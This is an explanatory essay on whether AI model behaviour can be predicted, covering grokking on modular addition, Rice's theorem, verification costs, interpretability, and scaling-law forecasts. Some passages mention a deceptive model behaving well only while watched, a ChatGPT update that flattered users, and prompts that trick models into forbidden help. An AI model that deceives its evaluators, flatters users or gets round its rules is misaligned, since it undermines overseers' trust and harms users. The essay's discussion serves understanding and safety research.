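Behaviour might be easier to predict from the weights if every network that learned a task performed it in the same way. Researchers have studied this most closely with modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It quickly got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen climbed to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

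A memorised table and a general method give the same answers on the training sums, so the loss alone gives little reason to prefer either. The difference came from weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method formed gradually while test scores were still poor, and that the scores jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the leftover memorisation as noise that had hampered the general method.

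The general method uses trigonometry, which nobody had put into the network. It goes like this:

1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it at an angle on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It multiplies these values for the two inputs a and b and combines the products to find the angle of their sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
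3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With k = 1 this would barely work, because the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998 and the correct one would score 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbour gets about −2, because the five waves are at different points in their cycles there.

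The evidence for this account is unusually good. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The team also replaced the network's output scores with the formula in step 3, fitting only the strength of each of the five waves, and this lowered the loss on unseen sums.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then showed that networks can learn this task differently. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network adds the two inputs' positions instead of multiplying them, treating each as an arrow from the centre of the circle (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025).

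A 12-hour clock illustrates this, with angles measured clockwise from the top. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°, and the sum of the two arrows points halfway between them, to 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. Eleven and three also make two, and their summed arrow points to 30°, which doubles to 60°. The summed arrows for all pairs with the same total lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different totals cut the disc into slices. Ten and four also make two, but they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their arrows cancel and leave no angle to double. A Pizza network therefore has to rely on its other frequencies for pairs that are nearly opposite, whereas a Clock network does not have this problem.

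*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can be enough to produce one method or the other. But it also argues that the two are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem is that several remainders together can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

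Research on multiplication supports the same conclusion. Networks trained to multiply on a clock had seemed to use a messier method than those trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the mathematical tool researchers used to analyse the networks. The right tool shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition by using exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³, or 3⁵, which is 5.

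So whether two networks use "different algorithms" depends partly on how finely the analyst describes them, as does the line between chance and ignorance. The finer description still matters for prediction, because it shows which sums a Pizza network is weakest on.

This research supports the view that a task does not determine the mechanism a network learns, at least in its details. But it also shows that weights are not inherently unreadable, since researchers read an algorithm out of a network's weights and tested it thoroughly. However, Nanda and colleagues did this after the network had learned the task, and the network had fewer than a quarter of a million parameters and a single, exactly defined task. They could also run it on every input it would ever receive.

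### Too many prompts to check

No one can do that with a language model. The earlier figure of about 10^470 possible prompts comes from 50,000 choices of token at each of 100 positions:

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (10^4.699)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10^470

If a billion computers had each tested a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now. Most of the 10^470 possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts. Current models also accept prompts thousands of times longer than 100 tokens.

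Yet people can know what a program will do even when it has a huge number of possible inputs. A program that doubles any whole number has infinitely many possible inputs, and one line of algebra proves that it never returns an odd number. Whether anyone can know this about a large network depends on whether a similar proof exists and whether anyone could find it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

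A result in computer science seems to rule out such proofs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would ever output a certain forbidden sentence. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P silently and then outputs the sentence. The second program outputs the sentence if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Turing showed this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

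Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that nobody can ever verify an AI system, does not strictly apply to a language model. Turing's argument needs programs that may run for ever, but a transformer performs a fixed number of operations for each token. If the developer limits the length of prompts and responses, the number of possible inputs is finite and every run ends. Trying every input would then decide any property of such a model, although no one could do this in practice. The theorem also rules out only a checker that works for every program, so people may still be able to prove what they need about a particular one, as with the program that doubles numbers. Models that run for long periods and store notes in outside files come closer to the situation Rice described, although a real computer's memory is finite too.

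### The cost of proving a property

The more relevant limit is how long it takes to find a proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks whose neurons change negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU. Verifying such a network means proving that for every input within certain bounds, the output stays within other bounds. This would be easy if we knew which neurons would output zero, because the rest of the network would then only multiply and add. But each neuron may or may not output zero, so 300 neurons have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90.

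Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases would also give a fast method for thousands of other notoriously hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let x, y and z each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The condition "x or y or z" then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

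This is 0 if all three are false, and 1 if at least one is true. A network can compute one such term for each condition in the puzzle and add them up, with some extra neurons to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. The total can equal the number of conditions only if they can all be satisfied at once. A method that could always quickly decide whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore also solve any puzzle of this kind quickly, and such puzzles are among the standard hard problems.

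Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of real networks from an experimental system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 neurons. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons in the equivalent layers, and its attention layers multiply activations together, an operation their method did not cover.

Even a perfect verifier would also need an exact statement to prove, and faster computers would not supply one. The aircraft properties were inequalities about distances, speeds and scores, but no one has a formula that picks out exactly those texts that would help someone make a nerve agent.

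### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, gives a more general reason to expect no shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he argued that many systems with simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left-hand neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no pattern that anyone has found, so people learn its colour at step one million by running a million steps.

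Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks in a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* In his view, training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and perform the task. If so, there may be no short, accurate account of how a network works.

The argument from irreducibility is the most sweeping part of the case and the least secure. Irreducibility is a conjecture even for Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example, and he has offered prize money for a proof that it has no shortcut. A network trained on modular addition might easily have looked irreducible too, until Nanda and colleagues found that a few lines of trigonometry described it. In a 2023 essay on how ChatGPT works, Wolfram argued that the more fully a system uses its computational power, the harder it is to train. A network that can be trained should therefore have some regularity for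 researchers to find.

Irreducibility would matter most for claims about all prompts, because the only way to establish them would be to test the model on every prompt, which nobody can do.

### Worst cases and typical networks

The main objection to these mathematical arguments is that they concern the worst case. NP-completeness means that some networks are probably very hard to verify, such as those built to encode a difficult puzzle, but the networks that training produces may be easier. Chip designers routinely use software to solve logic problems with millions of variables. The general problem is NP-complete, but the cases that come up in practice have structure that the software can exploit. A useful theory also doesn't have to be exact. No one can calculate the paths of all the molecules in a gas, but physicists predict its pressure very well.

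Networks show signs of regularities of this kind. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size and amount of training data. The seed studies found others, such as stable average accuracy and a chance of acquiring an ability that rises steadily with model size.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect reply to this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the present state of AI to alchemy, whose practitioners could produce effects but had no theory with which to predict them. A theory of neural networks that might be developed later doesn't help someone who has to decide about a model today. They also argue that a theory of typical behaviour would miss what matters most, which is how a system acts in conditions very different from its training. Their analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was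 a good source of energy, but people later invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. An observer who knew exactly what natural selection had favoured would have struggled to predict that.

The seed experiments partly support this reply. Networks from the same training plan mostly agreed where training data were plentiful but diverged on rare words, corrupted photographs and cities from different regions. A theory that predicts averages well could therefore still fail on the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. But several kinds of variation shrank as models grew, and no public experiment has measured how much remains in a commercial-size model.

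The reply also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very confident that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They defend this confidence by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. It is hard to predict where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but easy to predict that the ice will melt. Physicists can explain why the ice must melt because they have thermodynamics, an approximate theory of how large numbers of molecules typically behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks, so their confidence has to come from arguments other than those that make behaviour seem impossible to derive.

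## Three views on which the uncertainty is smaller or matters less

Some researchers think that a theory of neural networks will follow the technology, as thermodynamics followed the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, more than a century before anyone worked out what limits the performance of such engines. Other researchers put their hopes in tools for examining the inside of a trained network. Some people also think that users can often manage without knowing the mechanism, as they do with other people and with many medicines.

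### A theory of how networks learn

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, compares neural networks to steam engines in an October 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. For a long time, he says, people knew that steam engines worked but not how, and the effort to find out gave rise to thermodynamics. Ball sees mechanistic interpretability as a similar effort for neural networks. His analogy arguably suits a different line of research better, because the founders of thermodynamics measured heat, pressure and work from outside, without looking at what individual molecules were doing.

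In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, argued that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

efficiency ≤ 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C can turn at most 1 − 293/373, or 21%, of its heat into work, whatever its design.

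In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of this general kind for neural networks, which they call "learning mechanics". They think the obstacle so far has been complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can already record every step of training. But researchers lack a way to work out what billions of simple, known steps add up to.

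Simon and colleagues want to predict averages accurately for typical networks, not follow individual parameters. They are willing to give up guarantees about the worst case, so the proof that verifying a network is NP-complete is not an objection to their programme.

Part of their evidence is that researchers can already solve some simplified networks completely. A deep linear network is one whose layers only multiply and add, without the step that changes negative totals to zero. The smallest example multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. Suppose it has to learn to multiply by s, with half the squared error as the loss. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error, s − ab. If a and b start out equal and training takes very small steps, their product u = ab grows according to

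du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time. Growth is slow while u is near zero, speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. A strong pattern in the data, with s = 4, takes off long before a weak one with s = 1. If u starts at 0.001 for both, then by t = 2 the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely and only 5% of the weak one.

With suitable starting values, the equations for larger linear networks separate into many copies of this one, so these networks learn the strongest patterns first. Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, though nobody can solve their equations in this way.

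Researchers found other regularities by measurement before they could explain them. This is common in science, and Simon and colleagues give the laws of Kepler and Boyle among their examples. One regularity in networks concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a loss of ½λx², where λ is the sharpness, a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and x grows without limit. In experiments that compute every step from the whole training set, training still works even though the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and stays there. A learning rate of 0.01, for example, gives a sharpness near 200. Researchers have since explained why the sharpness stops climbing there, but not fully why it climbs. The scaling laws are at an earlier stage, since they fit the data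 well but nobody has settled what causes them.

Decades of work on machine learning theory have not yet produced such a theory. Simon and colleagues explain this by saying that researchers have only recently had large, successful networks to measure, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. They accept that a theory of language models will be "a heavy lift", but they expect theories of smaller parts of the problem to be useful in the meantime, and some already are. For example, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and then use it for a much larger one.

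They also divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology. Their own theory would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They say learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology, where most of the uncertainty that worries people lies. Thermodynamics left a similar gap. Carnot's limit did not help a mill owner work out whether his boiler would burst, which could depend on one corroded plate or a stuck valve, so he had to have the boiler inspected.

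### An "MRI for AI"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes developers will be able to inspect a new model with a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users trick it into giving forbidden help. Developers would use the scan as doctors use an MRI, diagnosing a fault, correcting it with further training, and scanning again to check the result. In April 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

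He doesn't think watching a model's behaviour can replace the scan, because a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield some information but is plainly unreliable. Watching behaviour also can't rule out prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, because at present the only way to learn that such a prompt exists is to find it. If researchers could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how it comes to release it, they might be able to block all these prompts at once. They would then have to examine one very large model instead of testing an almost endless list of inputs.

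Part of the argument that models are opaque because present tools are limited comes from the history of interpretability research. According to Amodei, when researchers first looked inside language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This held up progress until they found a way to identify combinations of neurons with clearer meanings. Some of the apparent jumble had therefore come from examining neurons one at a time.

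Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, adds that biologists have learned a lot from measurements far poorer than those available to neural network researchers. Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, and he expects AI models to take over much of the tedious work. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism. Ho says that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

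Ho's main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but the company had no good way to investigate this vague impression. He thinks that tools for comparing the model's internals before and after the update might have let OpenAI trace the impression to a specific change.

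Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier come away from interpretability research pessimistic, argued in October 2026 that neural networks are "already clean", meaning that people can read most of their neurons without first untangling them. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes his hope that researchers will solve interpretability by the time people need it most, and possibly quite soon. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

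Full access to a network can also be a reason for pessimism, as Ball argued in an earlier essay, *On AI "Black Boxes"* (2024). He observed that people can measure everything in a network with perfect precision and still not understand it. He compared networks to free markets, which produce order that no one designed, and thought some of what a network contains might never make sense to people. By October 2026 he was more hopeful, although he warned that Cammarata could be wrong about his breakthrough or about what it means.

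Even people who share Amodei's confidence in interpretability may have to make the most important decisions before it can remove most of the uncertainty. He thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the end of the period he was betting on.

### Trusting people and medicines

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, think that opening the black box of AI may prove impractical on its own. In a 2026 article for Warwick Business School, they point out that people deal with black boxes every day, since nobody can inspect the around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in a colleague's brain, or even in their own. People still predict and explain one another's behaviour well enough to run complex societies. They ask for reasons, pose hypothetical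 cases, and object when someone contradicts an earlier answer. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI models in the same way, both before release and for as long as they are in use.

Doctors have also long used drugs without knowing how they work. Trott mentions anaesthesia as something people understand less well than a toaster oven, though he doesn't suggest that such ignorance is harmless. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors prescribed it in the meantime because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. Regulators still approve drugs on evidence from trials, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. These cases, like the steam engine, count against Amodei's claim that people's ignorance of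 how AI works is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

The obvious reply, which Chater and Myers raise themselves, is that people are much more like each other than like machines. Humans share a brain design, an evolutionary history and the experience of living in a body, so a person can reasonably expect a stranger to have roughly similar goals and feelings. The reasons a language model gives for an answer may have no reliable connection with the computation that produced the answer.

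Medicines have a comparable advantage. Aspirin is the same molecule today as in 1899, and one patient's body works much like another's, so each patient who takes it adds to what doctors know about how it will affect the next. A developer who releases a new model has to rebuild much of the record of how it behaves, because it differs from the previous model in ways that nobody can fully list.

Chater and Myers answer that people have less insight into their own minds than they suppose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by showing volunteers pairs of photographs and asking which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch, and they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. If people often make up their reasons afterwards,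 shared biology can't make those reasons trustworthy. According to Chater and Myers, people can rely on one another because they test what others say and check it for consistency over time, and they can test a machine's answers too.

Simon and colleagues offer some evidence that networks with different starting values, sizes or architectures often come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity tends to grow as models get larger and better. If so, each model is not an entirely new kind of system, and some of what researchers learn about one should apply to the next. But they warn that the amount of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The seed experiments also showed that networks that behave alike on familiar inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

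Johansson and Hall's result only partly answers the worry about shared biology. It shows that people's explanations are weak evidence about their minds, but biology also limits what people are likely to do. Someone who invents a reason for liking a face will still get tired, fear injury and need years to learn a dangerous skill. Most of her mistakes are also particular to her, whereas identical copies of a model tend to make the same ones.

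Questioning is weakest against deliberate deception, as Amodei's terrorist example suggests. Chater and Myers concede that a capable system could pass all their checks while trying to deceive its questioners, and they agree that understanding its internals still matters a great deal for safety. Unlike detectives, questioners can put the same question to thousands of copies that don't remember one another's answers, although copies with identical weights might all tell the same lie.

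AI companies already do much of what Chater and Myers recommend. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes laboratories testing a model as one might test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, where his team checks whether a model's safeguards and good behaviour hold up. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

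### Four questions that separate the views

Evidence can help to decide between these views and the sceptical one on four questions:

1. Can anyone predict a model's behaviour from its training plan, before training it?
2. Can people who read a model's internals predict what it will do, including on prompts that nobody has tried?
3. Can tests show how likely a rare failure is, even when the testers have seen none?
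4. Do findings from the laboratory still hold when the public uses the model, in situations that the researchers did not set up?

Few of the people who hold these views have answered all four questions directly, so parts of the table extend their arguments.

| Question | A theory of learning | Reading the internals | Trust without mechanism | The sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Yes for averages such as overall error; specific behaviours will take much longer | Only in outline, so developers must inspect the finished model | Probably not, but users can manage without it | Averages at best, which leaves out the most worrying behaviour |
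| Internals | Yes, if theory can put ideas such as "feature" on a firm footing | Yes, for most serious problems, by about 2035 | Useful for safety and debugging, but often impractical on its own | Helpful clues, but no complete account in time |
| Tests of rare failures | Not from averages alone | Tests will miss some failures, but a scan could find what causes them | Well enough for everyday trust, if people keep questioning the model | No, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts |
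| Laboratory to deployment | Yes, in conditions that the theory covers | Yes, if developers keep scanning the model while it is in use | Only partly, so users must keep checking | Often not, because real use can differ greatly from training and testing |

A person can be pessimistic about one of these questions and optimistic about another. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead that researchers could make an AI reach its answers through a process that breaks down into parts people can understand. In his 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball was almost as doubtful about understanding the inside of models, but he expected careful engineering to make them "fairly predictable,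 maybe even very predictable".

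## Can a model's behaviour be predicted from its training plan?

Before a large training run, developers can usually forecast the average loss the model will reach. Their forecasts of its scores on particular tasks are much less reliable, and the largest surprises have been in how models tend to act. Some of those surprises came from fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples, which a person could have read beforehand.

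### Forecasting the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor cannot always tell which word comes next. The second term adds the loss caused by the model's limited size, and the third adds the loss caused by limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

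For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two penalties are

A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

and the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Since the loss is −ln p, this corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%. A perfect predictor would give it about 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla, to test their forecasts. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute (the amount of calculation that training takes). The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so the smaller Chinchilla should have been better. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, although it was more than four times the size of any model used to fit the formula.

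A scaling law that fits small models well can also mislead developers about how to train large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. By then several companies had built very large models and trained them on too little text. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the discrepancy to the learning rate, which Kaplan's team had lowered on the same schedule in every run, regardless of the run's length. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes other causes that later researchers found, such as Kaplan's choice to leave some parameters out of the count.

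The constants of the newer formula also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The formula that best fit these points had noticeably different constants. Hoffmann's team had averaged errors where they should have summed them, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by roughly 13% for a typical dataset. With the unrounded constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.92 instead of 1.94.

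| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter at that scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The two fits give nearly the same result for Chinchilla but differ on how much further models could improve. The practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, held up better than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached that ratio by two other methods and used it for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later confirmed the advice. Many developers now deliberately depart from it because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run.

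### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) remains one of the clearer public records of forecasts for a large commercial model. The company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, and without using any results from it, the team very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

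OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Performance on a single problem sometimes got worse as models grew, so the team looked at the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so the pass rates approach 100%. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It showed the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and said that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

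This method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore provides no direct evidence about tasks that all the small models fail, where a forecast would be most useful.

OpenAI said that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test than smaller ones. Someone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

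OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat its forecasts. The forecasts also covered only loss and coding ability, not how the model would treat its users.

### Why the loss leaves abilities open

A model can get much better at a rare skill with almost no change in its average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. A forecast of average loss that is accurate to two decimal places could not show whether the model had learned to add.

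*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the performance of smaller models alone cannot predict it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability often came from the way researchers scored the answers. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises their argument, steady progress in x looks like a sudden leap when the score behaves like x^n, especially if researchers have tested only a few sizes of model.

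Take a task whose answer is ten tokens long, and count it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the model's per-token accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, while its exact-match score on the task rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who plotted only the exact-match score might report that the model had gained a new ability.

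Schaeffer's argument explains the leap but does not make it easy to forecast. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90, give or take 0.05, the exact-match score on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Exact match is also not always an artificial measure, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

Some jumps in ability remain even under smoother scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well if they shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture. But on certain tasks, an ability appeared only when the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. If all the small models have losses above that threshold, researchers cannot use their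 results to locate it.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that this debate about scores and thresholds misses the point. He regards a network as a complex system, like those in physics or biology, whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from its individual neurons. He may be right about that, but OpenAI based its coding forecasts on measurements of smaller models, which doesn't require working out behaviour from neurons. Experiments can test whether this method works for a given ability.

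Part of the difficulty is in the measurements. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer's group traced the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrongly if they have 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. A forecaster who predicts the 0.30 exactly therefore can't tell whether the model will answer correctly without also predicting the probabilities of the wrong options.

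A test can also be too coarse to register early progress. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100,000 will usually both score zero if testers allow ten attempts. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu and colleagues designed a measure called PassUntil to detect such small improvements, and used it on small models to derive a scaling law for individual tasks. Other researchers look for simpler tasks on which small models' scores correlate with the ability that appears later.

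### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task performance follows a simple curve. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had reported that it scales reliably. In the best case, performance y depends on the model's perplexity x, a measure based on its loss, as

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

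Performance improved in this smooth way on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, it fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The tasks included several of the field's standard tests, so they were not chosen for their odd results.

Small changes in method could alter the result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers need to measure loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that which of two training collections came out better for one reading-comprehension test depended on whether loss was measured on web pages or computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's. The groups had used different architectures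 and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices.

These results probably make forecasting look somewhat worse than it is for a well-resourced developer. The models in one of the two groups had at most a billion parameters, and a company that keeps its methods constant avoids some of the discrepancies. One failure was due to a lack of data. One group's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in the other group, where the losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome the problem, much as training neural networks went from unreliable to routine.

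The newest overview, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reports that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. It also describes a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that as long as the pre-training data stayed the same, a model's loss corresponded to its capabilities across changes in size, training settings, architecture and the way text was split into tokens.

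This is compatible with Lourie's findings. If two models share their training data and reach the same loss, a developer who has tested one can predict a good deal about the other. But a developer planning a model with a lower loss than any so far has no existing model at that loss to test. She has to extend a curve of task performance past its last measured point, and on most of Lourie's tasks the curve did not have a simple shape.

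### Emergent misalignment

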